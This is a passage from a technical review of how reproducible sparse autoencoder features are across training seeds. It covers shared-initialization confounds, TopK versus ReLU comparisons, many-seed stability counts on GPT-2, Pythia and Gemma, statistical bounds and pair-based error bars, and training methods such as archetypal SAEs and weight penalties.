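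The "same partner" figures are weak evidence of common structure. If each SAE's encoder starts as a copy of its decoder, the encoder and decoder matchings between two SAEs are identical before training. Every feature then has the "same partner" in both matchings, even if the two SAEs have unrelated random directions. A figure of 66.6% after a short run could partly reflect this initialization.

### Shared starting weights

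A more serious confound arises when both SAEs start from the same weights. Each feature then has an identical copy in the other SAE before training, so agreement starts at its maximum. Training moves the copies apart, but some of the initial similarity can remain, and rarely active features may barely move. A match may therefore reflect the shared initialization rather than what the SAEs learned from the model.

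The Gemma Scope SAEs have this problem because they all started from one seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers. Any two of them with the same dimensions and width could have identical starting directions, even if they belong to different layers. Researchers also can't use the collection to test seed dependence, because it contains no second seed.

Comparing feature numbers is a simple way to check whether two runs began with the same weights. If the starting weights differ, the feature numbers in one run are unrelated to those in the other. When features are paired one-to-one at random, on average only one pair has matching numbers, regardless of the SAEs' width. Paulo and Belrose list the numbers of five matched pairs, such as 12314 with 6024, and the numbers differ in all five.

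*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* lists three matched pairs of features between the 5-million-token SAE and the reference. In two of the pairs, both features have the same number (2782 and 1507). If the numbering were unrelated, the chance of two such coincidences among three pairs would be about one in 90 million with at least 16,384 features, so the SAEs almost certainly started from the same weights. The pair numbered 2782 had an average cosine below 0.2. One feature was described as relating to the word "average" and nearby mathematical expressions, and the other to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. Their directions have little else in common, so the shared number is probably a remnant of the starting weights.

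Keeping the starting weights fixed is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of data. But the resulting fractions do not estimate agreement between independent runs, and new seeds would probably lower them. The 28.9% at 50 million tokens is therefore not directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

Li's experiments on Pythia 70M compared six runs with different starting weights and two further runs that shared their starting weights but saw the data in different orders. All SAEs had 16,384 features and trained on 200 million activations. About 20% of features had a nearest neighbour with a cosine of at least 0.9 in a run with a different start, compared with 30% for the two runs with a common start. One-to-one partners reproduced 22% of the map between layers for runs with different starts and 35% for the two with a common start. The common start therefore raised agreement by about half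 on both measures, even though the data order had changed. There was only one pair with a common start, so its variability is unknown.

### TopK against ReLU

Song and colleagues compared different types of SAE, including Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Ranked by each type's best PW-MCC score, TopK came first on both language models.

| SAE type | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
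|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The order of the other types is less settled. JumpReLU ranked fifth of these six on Pythia but was practically tied for second on Gemma.

On GPT-2, however, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. They suggest that the abrupt TopK rule is part of the cause. A tiny change in the encoder's values can swap one active feature for another, which may make training more likely to settle on different solutions.

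Song and colleagues obscure this disagreement in their review of earlier work. They cite Paulo and Belrose for overlap "sometimes as low as 30% for Standard SAEs", where "standard" means ReLU with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose measured the 30% on a TopK SAE, so the citation wrongly makes it look like evidence for moving to TopK.

Rarely active features could explain why ReLU did so badly in Song and colleagues' experiments. Their ReLU SAEs had more dead features than their TopK SAEs and a larger share of features in the lowest frequency bands, which add little to the average. If the regularly active ReLU features agreed as well as the TopK ones, at 0.82, and the rest agreed only at the chance level of about 0.15, then about half of the dictionary would have to be at chance to bring the average down to 0.47 on Pythia. On Gemma, where chance is about 0.09, the share would be roughly three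 in ten. Both shares are plausible for SAEs with many dead features. Scoring only the live features would test this explanation.

Dead features could have had the opposite effect in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. That study used the same batch size and range of L1 penalties as Song and colleagues, but ReLU had a higher shared fraction than BatchTopK on all three language models (32.2% versus 14.9% on Pythia 160M at 50 million tokens). If the SAEs started from the same weights, features that never became active could have stayed close to their common starting directions and counted as matches, whereas they would have counted as failures with different seeds.

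The distribution of cosines at 5 million tokens fits this suspicion. On Pythia, 29.8% of the ReLU features passed a threshold of 0.5, and 23.5% passed at 0.7. The BatchTopK figures fell from 7.8% to 1.7%. A group of ReLU features was already very close to the reference after 1% of the data, as we would expect if many had hardly moved. But the same pattern would appear if ReLU SAEs learn some common features early, so the figures don't prove the explanation.

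Unequal reconstruction might account for Paulo and Belrose's result, but shared starting weights can't, because their seeds differed. At the same sparsity, a ReLU SAE often reconstructs less well than a TopK SAE, since the L1 penalty shrinks its activations. Li measured public SAEs with 32,768 features on two layers of a version of Pythia 70M. The ReLU SAEs left 17% and 22% of the variance unexplained, compared with 13% and 16% for TopK, although the amount of training and the sparsity also differed. An SAE that captures mainly the most common structure may agree better across seeds simply because it leaves out the rest. Paulo and Belrose matched the two types on sparsity, which doesn't rule this out.

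Sparsity also differs widely in some comparisons. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, two of the ReLU SAEs with 16,384 features on Gemma had more than 900 active features per token after full training, while the BatchTopK SAEs were set to 80 or 160. Song and colleagues chose the sparsity of each SAE type separately to maximise agreement, so they compared the types at the best settings they found rather than at equal sparsity or reconstruction.

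The measure itself can reverse the order. For Qwen3 8B at 50 million tokens, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* gives shared fractions at three thresholds:

| SAE type | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 72.8% | 49.5% | 18.2% |
| ReLU | 61.7% | 41.4% | 29.5% |

BatchTopK had a higher matched fraction than ReLU at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, but a lower one at 0.7. An average such as PW-MCC includes the moderate matches that a threshold of 0.7 discards, so it can rank the two types in the opposite order from the matched fraction at 0.7. On Pythia 160M, however, ReLU had the higher fraction at all three thresholds.

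The choice of measure is therefore unlikely to settle the dispute. Gerasimov and colleagues, who used many more seeds, also found ReLU the most stable on GPT-2 at every threshold. Among comparisons with different starting weights, both results in favour of ReLU come from GPT-2, and Song and colleagues' results in favour of TopK come from Pythia and Gemma. The language model may matter as much as the type of SAE. Testing this would require training both types on all three models from different seeds, matching them on reconstruction as well as sparsity, and counting live features separately.

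## Experiments with many seeds: how often one feature comes back

If two runs share 75% of their features, each feature might have a 75% chance of returning in another run, or three quarters of the features might always return and the rest never. Telling these cases apart takes many runs and a count of how often each feature returns.

Gerasimov and colleagues made such counts to estimate each feature's reappearance probability, its chance of finding a match in a fresh run. They take one run as the anchor and compare each of its features with $N$ other runs:

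$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\, d_i\cdot d_j^{(k)}\ge 0.7\Big\},$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of the anchor's feature $i$ and $d_j^{(k)}$ is that of feature $j$ in run $k$, all of length one. The average of $\hat p_i$ over the dictionary is the nearest-neighbour matched fraction averaged over the $N$ runs, so it is comparable to the decoder-only matched fractions of smaller experiments. Only the starting weights varied, so the probabilities don't cover changes in the data or its order.

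### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

The main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and $k=64$, each trained on activations from a billion tokens at layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream. Each feature in the anchor run could therefore have a match in any of the other 95 runs. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its estimated probability is at least 0.95, which here means a match in at least 91 of the 95 other runs. They call it unstable if the estimate is at most 0.05, which means a match in no more than four. By these definitions, 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

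They write that relatively few features lie in the middle, but by these figures 38% do. Their description fits the shape of the histogram, where the middle features are spread thinly over a wide range of probabilities, while more than half the dictionary is in the top twentieth of the probability scale. For the overall average to be 0.75, the middle features must return in about 60% of runs on average.

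Some features only just miss the cut-off for stability. Among features with good written explanations, 6,547 were stable and another 1,053 had probabilities between 0.90 and 0.95. If good explanations are equally common in both ranges, about 8% of the dictionary lies just below the cut-off. A similar estimate puts 2% just above the cut-off for instability. That still leaves more than a quarter of all features with a probability between 0.10 and 0.90, and there is no yes-or-no answer to whether these features reproduce.

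A second table in the paper lists 8.0% of features as unstable and 44.7% as stable for the same layer and width, with no explanation of the difference. Those figures leave 47% of the dictionary in the middle group.

These SAEs were more reproducible than those Paulo and Belrose trained on Pythia 160M, where about 35% of features had no counterpart in any of eight other runs. The GPT-2 figures imply that at most about a fifth of features would go unmatched in eight runs, even if the middle features were as polarised as possible. The two experiments used different language models, SAE widths, activation types and matching rules.

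### What separates stable from unstable features

On average, stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%. More of the stable features also had very large activations.

The written explanations differed more clearly. Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B write and test an explanation for each feature, and kept those with a detection score above 0.7. Explanations of unstable features were mostly about the surface of the text, such as the substring "wr" at the start of words. Explanations of stable features were more often about how words are used, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "so as to". The table gives the share of explanations that contain certain words.

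| Word in the explanation | Probability below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.95 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |

The biggest change comes at the bottom of the range, where features that return in 5–10% of runs have far fewer explanations about word beginnings than those that return in under 5%. At the top, features on either side of the 0.95 cut-off have similar explanations, so the boundary of the stable group seems to be mostly a convention.

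After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 new features as stable or unstable from their explanations alone, where guessing would get 50. All the examples came from the two extreme groups, so the test doesn't show how well GPT-5 would sort the features in between.

To measure how much the features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set some of them to zero and checked how well the SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activations. They also put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. The researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. They repeated each test with ten random selections.

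Removing unstable features lowered explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on prediction. Removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. Stable features activated more often on average, but the unstable selection still accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations, based on average frequencies. The comparison did not correct for the larger activations of some stable features, which may explain part of the difference in damage.

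Given this result, researchers studying how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text lose little by ignoring the unstable tenth of the dictionary. This may not hold for rare behaviours, because a feature that matters a great deal on a few inputs can have almost no effect on average loss.

### Subspaces that recur

Unstable features might point in unrelated directions in each run, or different runs might divide the same region of activation space differently. To find out, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the unstable features of different runs as groups. Let the columns of $X_s$ be the decoder directions of the unstable features in run $s$, and let $P_a$ project onto the $r$ leading directions of the unstable features in another run $a$. The share of run $s$'s unstable directions that lies in run $a$'s subspace is

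$$\frac{\|P_aX_s\|^2}{\|X_s\|^2}.$$

This share was close to the one they got with run $s$'s own $r$ leading directions. So the unstable features of one run predict where those of another will lie, even though few individual directions match.

This alone is weak evidence that unstable features occupy a special region. They spread over roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and if all decoder directions lie more along some dimensions than others, any two groups of features will overlap to some extent.

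In a second, more specific test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to pick out one run's unstable features from their decoder directions, then applied it to another run. It worked almost equally well there. The F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features found with the share of flagged features that were unstable, was about 0.73 when "unstable" meant no match in any other run, and 0.67 when it meant a match in at most 10%. Calling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. Unstable features therefore lie in a recognisable part of the space, which is much the same in every run.

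Failing to find a match for a feature in another run is therefore poor evidence that the run missed the underlying information. The run may have covered the same subspace with different directions, as happened with the features confined to a plane in the same team's synthetic data. But a recurring subspace isn't enough to support a claim about one unstable feature. If another run divides the subspace differently, there is better evidence for the subspace than for any single direction in it.

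### Differences between SAE types and models

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the count for five types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | In between | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 18.7% | 81.0% |
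| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 23.0% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 32.8% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 36.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 38.0% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 25.6% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 32.7% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 34.6% | 62.0% |
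| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 36.0% | 60.2% |

For TopK SAEs, better reconstruction came with less stability. Raising $k$ from 32 to 80 improved explained variance by 0.04 and more than doubled the share of unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also see this trade-off across SAE types, since ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed worst at similar sparsity.

Reconstruction doesn't explain the whole difference. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features and the TopK SAE with 32 had almost the same explained variance, 0.856 and 0.862, but 76.4% of the ReLU features were stable, compared with 61.9% for TopK. At an explained variance of 0.902, JumpReLU had a third as many unstable features as TopK. So on this layer of GPT-2, the advantage of ReLU over TopK that Paulo and Belrose reported doesn't come only from ReLU leaving more of the activations unexplained. But ReLU needed nearly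 three times as many active features as TopK to reach similar explained variance, so no comparison here matches both sparsity and reconstruction.

The next table shows how much TopK results vary across language models and layers.

| Language model | Layer | Unstable, 16,384 features | Stable, 16,384 features | Unstable, 65,536 features | Stable, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% | 8.8% | 38.7% |
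| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% | 5.1% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% | 4.0% | 43.3% |
| Pythia 160M | 4 | 13.6% | 42.1% | 4.9% | 63.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 7 | 6.2% | 51.3% | 46.8% | 31.6% |
| Pythia 160M | 10 | 6.4% | 46.1% | 11.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% | 2.1% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% | 2.0% | 50.9% |

Dictionary width had no consistent effect on stability. Quadrupling the number of features raised the stable share by 21 percentage points on layer 4 of Pythia but lowered it by 20 points on layer 7, where almost half the dictionary became unstable. On layer 7 of Gemma, the stable and unstable shares both fell, so more features ended up in between. A stability figure from one layer therefore doesn't reliably predict stability in other layers, even in the same model.

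Longer training reduces the share of unstable features, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount of training in the main GPT-2 setting from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off near 8%, not far below the 9.8% at a billion tokens in the comparison of SAE types. The stable share kept rising, but ever more slowly, so its later gains came mostly from features in between the stable and unstable groups.

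*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, which used three seeds per setting on Pythia 70M, found a much larger effect of training length for short training runs. Of the features without mixed results, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. With $k=256$, stability stayed near zero throughout. About 69% of the features at that setting were dead, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable, compared with about 64% of all features at $k=64$.

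### What a given number of seeds can show

Few teams can train 96 SAEs, so it helps to know how much a smaller number can establish. Suppose a feature finds a match in all $N$ fresh runs. If its reappearance probability is $p$, the chance of this perfect record is $p^N$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}}=0.05^{1/N}.$$

By the same reasoning, if a feature finds no match in any run, the upper bound on its probability is $1-0.05^{1/N}$.

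| Fresh runs, $N$ | Matched in every run: $p$ is at least | Matched in no run: $p$ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 95 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The anchor run doesn't count towards $N$, because it supplied the feature. Three seeds therefore give only two fresh runs, and a feature that matches in both could still be absent from three quarters of future runs. The nine seeds in Paulo and Belrose give eight fresh runs per feature, and a match in all eight is enough to show that the feature returns in more than half of runs. Showing that a feature returns with a probability of at least 0.95 takes 59 fresh runs, or 60 SAEs in total, with a match in every fresh run.

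Intermediate match probabilities are uncertain even with many runs. A feature that matches in 71 of 95 runs has an estimated probability of 0.75, with a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 0.82. Chance can also put a feature near a cut-off on the wrong side of it. A feature with a true probability of 0.90 has a 3% chance of reaching the 0.95 cut-off with 95 comparisons, but a 39% chance with 20.

The 52% stable share on GPT-2 comes from the 0.95 rule. The averages of Gerasimov and colleagues imply that roughly 64–73% of the same features would match in both of two fresh runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses this two-run rule, so its 64% at $k=64$ is not evidence that its SAEs were more stable.

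The bounds in the table assume that nothing is known about other features, so they become pessimistic once someone has run many seeds in the same setting. On the GPT-2 SAEs, a randomly chosen feature has a 75% chance of a match in a new run. Based on the same averages, a feature that matched in one run has an 85–97% chance of matching in the next, and a feature that failed to match has an 8–44% chance. One extra seed is therefore nearly worthless as proof unless the distribution of match probabilities is known, in which case it is quite informative.

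### Thirty-six pairs from nine runs

Nine seeds give 36 pairs but only nine independent runs. When a paper counts how often one feature from a fixed anchor run comes back, the other eight runs are independent of one another, so the bounds above apply with $N=8$. But if it averages over all pairs to describe the training method, it can't treat them as 36 independent samples, because many pairs share a run.

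Suppose the matched fraction for runs $i$ and $j$ is

$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+a_j+e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average, $a_i$ is how much run $i$ tends to agree with other runs, compared with a typical run, and $e_{ij}$ is specific to the pair. With $n$ runs, the variance of the average over all pairs is

$$\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{n}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)}.$$

Treating the pairs as independent gives a variance of $2(2\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2)/(n(n-1))$ instead. If all the variation comes from the runs, this is too small by a factor of $n-1$. With nine runs, the variance is eight times too small and the error bars are about 2.8 times too short. If $\sigma_a$ is two percentage points, the margin of error for the average should be about ±2.6 points, but the incorrect calculation gives ±0.9.

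Political scientists face the same problem when they study pairs of countries, because a change of leader in one country affects its relations with all the others. In *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013) derived a correction that allows for correlation between any two pairs that share a member. In their simulations, methods that ignored this correlation greatly understated the uncertainty. They judged their correction reliable with about 50 to 100 units, far more than the number of SAEs in most studies.

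Another approach is to resample runs instead of pairs. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) did this for a different purpose in *The MultiBERTs*. They trained the language model BERT 25 times, with new starting weights and a new data order each time. They then proposed a bootstrap that repeatedly samples both seeds and test examples, with replacement, so that the spread of the results reflects chance variation in both.

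A bootstrap for pairs also has to handle drawing the same SAE twice, because comparing the two copies would give a perfect match and inflate the average. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) describes a version called the vertex bootstrap, which replaces these self-comparisons with randomly chosen comparisons between different units. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2019), in *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays*, proved that bootstraps adapted to paired data converge to the right answer as the number of units grows. With only five or nine runs, it is safer to also show each run's average agreement with the others, so readers can see whether one run is unusual.

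*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with only 15 features five times and reports an average matched fraction of 93.3%, or 14 of 15 features, over all ten pairs of runs. The average doesn't show whether the same feature fails each time or a different one does. Each feature could also be checked against only four other runs, so even matching in all four would establish only that its probability of reappearing is at least 0.47. The result is still good evidence that this small dictionary is much more reproducible than Paulo and Belrose's large ones, because that conclusion doesn't require a precise estimate.

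### Why claims from a single run are fragile

A single run can show that one SAE has a feature with certain properties, but it can't directly show that the training procedure tends to produce that feature. Sellam and colleagues distinguish in the same way between one trained BERT model and the procedure that produced it. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the original BERT outperformed all 25 of their retrained models, so a researcher who had only the original would have overestimated what the procedure usually achieves. Small differences in the training setup may also have contributed to the gap.

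An SAE feature picked at random from the main GPT-2 experiment has a 10% chance of being unstable and a 38% chance of falling between stable and unstable. But researchers usually search thousands of features for one that fits a concept or has a striking effect, and this search can favour features that arose by chance.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) discusses false positives in an SAE with 32,000 features. If no feature had a real connection to a concept, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 1,600. According to the study, most such discoveries may be false without a correction for the number of tests. Choosing only the best feature doesn't solve the problem, because the highest of 16,384 random scores is typically about four standard deviations above the average.

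The chosen feature's score will also tend to be too high, because estimates selected for being large tend to exceed the true values. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments with many treatments, explains this effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Measuring the feature again on new text corrects the score, but it doesn't test whether another run would find the feature. The feature may be an accident of the SAE's starting weights, which stay the same however much new text the researcher uses.

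Selecting features with good explanations does little to filter out unstable ones. In the GPT-2 experiment, there were about 5.3 stable features for every unstable one, and keeping only features with a detection score above 0.7 raises that ratio to just 6.4. Perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones, so keeping only features with perfect scores would raise the ratio to about 24. But a perfect score meant only that there were no errors on a small set of text passages, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that SAEs and other interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

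Selection can also mislead researchers who train several seeds. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.7 has a 6% chance of matching in all of eight fresh runs, so about 58 of 1,000 such features would do so by luck. Researchers who select the features that matched in every run and then cite those matches as evidence of reliability use the same data twice. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping". An unbiased estimate requires runs that were not used for the selection.

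These results don't show that most features found in a single run are accidents. In the main GPT-2 experiment, the typical feature came back in most runs, and the features that contributed most to reconstruction and prediction were mostly stable. Frequent features also came back more often on average. Barez and colleagues describe a similar pattern across the field, where frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable and rare or context-specific ones vary.

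As in the experiments with few seeds, however, how often a feature is active is a weak guide to whether that particular feature is stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tested how well measurements from one run predict stability. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5. Activation frequency alone scored 0.61 on Pythia 70M and 0.49 on GPT-2. The GPT-2 result is compatible with stable features being more active on average, because a few very active features can raise an average without helping to rank the rest. The test left out the rarest features, those active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens.

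Other measurements better predicted whether a feature would return. On Pythia 70M, a feature's contribution to reconstruction when active scored 0.80, which fits the result of removing features from the GPT-2 SAEs. The best single predictor, at 0.82, was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Features in crowded areas were more likely to return, although the researchers had expected the opposite because a crowded area seems to leave more freedom in how to place the directions.

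This finding is compatible with unstable features occupying fewer dimensions, because several hundred dimensions still leave room for features to lie far apart and crowding depends only on the ten closest neighbours. Crowded areas might instead contain families of related features that every run learns. Chance matches between neighbouring features could produce the same pattern, but the matched features were mostly active on the same tokens.

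Combining six measurements raised the score to 0.87, so one run contains a good deal of information about which features will return. The classifier's task was easier than a researcher's would be, though, because it excluded the features that matched in only one of the two other runs, about one in eight. The classifier also needed stability labels from several seeds for training. Once trained on Pythia 70M, it worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.41, worse than guessing, but this rose to 0.77 after the researchers rescaled the measurements to GPT-2's own averages and spreads. Applying a classifier from an early stage of training to the finished SAEs gave only 0.70, because the mix of stable and unstable features had changed by then.

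## Training methods that raise the matched fraction

Ordinary training produces partly different features in each run. Several modified training methods raise the matched fraction, some of them many times over. It is harder to tell whether the features also improve, because a method can raise agreement just by restricting what each run can learn.

### Agreement without learning

Starting two SAEs from the same weights can inflate their matched fraction. In the extreme case, where both SAEs keep the same random decoder directions throughout training, the matched fraction is 100% at any threshold, even though the directions contain no information about the model.

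Standard quality measures would hardly reveal the problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, random baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on reconstruction, interpretability and two other measures. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, which tests whether a few features can detect a known concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's behaviour. A method that kept directions near a common starting point could therefore produce near-perfect agreement and respectable benchmark scores.

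In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) distinguish stability, which is agreement between runs at the end of training, from stabilisation, which is when runs that start differently move closer together during training. Only stabilisation shows that the data favour particular features. To check for it, they plot the distance between two runs throughout training. If the runs stabilise, the distance starts near the value for random dictionaries and falls. If it starts at zero, the runs began with the same dictionary, so their agreement at the end is not evidence of convergence.

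### Directions anchored to data points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tied each decoder direction to real activations. They group the activations into clusters and represent each cluster by its average, called a centroid. Each decoder direction must be a weighted average of centroids, and in a relaxed version it may also deviate slightly:

$$d_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j+r_i,\qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1,\quad \|r_i\|\le\delta,$$

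where $c_j$ are the centroids and $\delta$ limits the deviation $r_i$. On DINOv2, an image model from Meta, the relaxed version had a mean matched cosine of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK SAEs. Explained variance was almost the same, at 0.893 and 0.895.

Fel and colleagues also ran two tests that don't require a second training run. In the first, each image combined four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and they checked whether a single feature could signal the presence of each object. Archetypal SAEs reached an accuracy of 0.94–0.96 and TopK SAEs 0.81–0.83. Always answering "absent" would score between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK SAEs may have done little better than that. The second test measured how well the dictionary aligned with the directions an image classifier uses for its classes. For a vision transformer and 32,000 features, the relaxed version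 of the archetypal SAE raised this score from 0.29 to as much as 0.50.

The decoder starts out the same in every run, which explains the agreement between runs more simply than the constraint does. All runs use the same centroids, and each decoder direction starts as exactly one of them. A new seed changes the encoder's starting weights and the order of the data, but not the decoder's starting directions.

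Brzozowski and Chung tested archetypal SAEs with random starting decoders, using Pythia 160M and 4,096 features. The mean nearest-neighbour cosine between two runs began at about 0.12, close to the 0.13 expected for random directions, and reached 0.65 after 50 million tokens. The archetypal runs did converge, but more slowly than ordinary TopK SAEs, which lack the archetypal constraint and reached 0.83.

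They also tried the reverse, starting ordinary TopK SAEs from the centroids. The table gives the mean cosine under one-to-one matching.

| SAE | Mean cosine, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Mean cosine, Pythia | Explained variance, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 0.573 | 0.80 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, centroid start | 0.76 | 0.542 | 0.83 | 0.758 |
| TopK, centroid start | 0.93 | 0.570 | 0.89 | 0.914 |

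On both models, the shared start produced more agreement and better reconstruction without the constraint than with it. On Pythia, the constraint lowered explained variance by 0.16.

A large average activation also inflates the cosine similarity between centroids, because they all point partly in its direction. The typical cosine between two centroids was 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2 before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average, and practically zero afterwards. An offset of 0.36 effectively lowers the match threshold. If two directions share this offset and their remaining parts have a cosine of $c$, their total cosine is $0.36+0.64c$, which reaches 0.7 when $c$ is only 0.53. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which would remove the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

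The critique is based on small experiments, with images of rabbits, one layer of Pythia and no search over settings. It also does not refute the object and classifier tests. But neither of those tests included an ordinary SAE initialized from the centroids, so the initialization might explain those gains too. The method has little independent support on text. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from it, and *Beyond SAEs* omits it from its comparison for lack of stable results.

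### Penalties on the weights

Jedryszek and Crook add a term to the usual loss that penalises large encoder and decoder weights. Their L2 version penalises the sum of squared weights. When the decoder directions have a fixed length of one, this penalty can shrink only the encoder weights.

In an experiment on handwritten digits with three seeds, the L2 penalty raised the strict shared fraction of live features from 1.7% to 22.5%. But the share of all features with a nearest-neighbour cosine above 0.7 fell from 48.3% to 42.9%, and the average cosine fell from 0.48 to 0.39. Whether the penalty improved reproducibility here depends on the measure and on which features are counted.

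The results on Pythia 70M were more consistent. At all four sparsity levels tested, the strict shared fraction of live features rose from under 2% to about 35%, again with three seeds. The average nearest-neighbour cosine of live features rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

With 40 active features per token, the penalised SAE had only 1,699 live features, compared with 16,384 in the ordinary one. So although the matched fraction grew more than seventeenfold, the number of shared features may have less than doubled, from at most about 330 to about 600.

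Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones. They did not run that comparison, but their suspicion is plausible because Peng and colleagues had earlier found much higher matched fractions in narrow SAEs than in wide ones. Agreement without the penalty was also unusually low. Fewer than 10% of the unpenalised features had a nearest neighbour above 0.7, whereas *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found 64% of features stable in one setting on Pythia 70M. A penalty might improve agreement less in SAEs that already agree.

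There is some evidence of improvement beyond agreement. Jedryszek and Crook tested steering, which adds a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations as it generates text. They used a language model to judge whether the text had shifted towards the feature's described concept. The success rate roughly doubled, from 57 of 900 attempts (6.3%) to 72 of 555 (13.0%).

The second figure excludes 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE, because they did not receive a valid explanation and the researchers did not steer with them. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE received one. If all 115 counted as failures, the success rate would be 8.0%, and its difference from 6.3% could easily be due to chance ($p\approx0.17$). The doubling therefore applies only to surviving features that have an explanation. The average interpretability score of those features did not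 change.

Jedryszek and Crook measured reconstruction by how well Pythia still predicted text, rather than by explained variance. Penalised SAEs often offered some of the best trade-offs across this measure and several benchmarks, so their main known drawback is the loss of features.

A different constraint improved both agreement and reconstruction. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) require the inner product of each feature's encoder direction $e$ and decoder direction $d$ to equal one. If a single feature with no offsets reconstructs an input $x$ perfectly, then $x=(e\cdot x)\,d$, and taking the inner product of both sides with $e$ gives $e\cdot d=1$.

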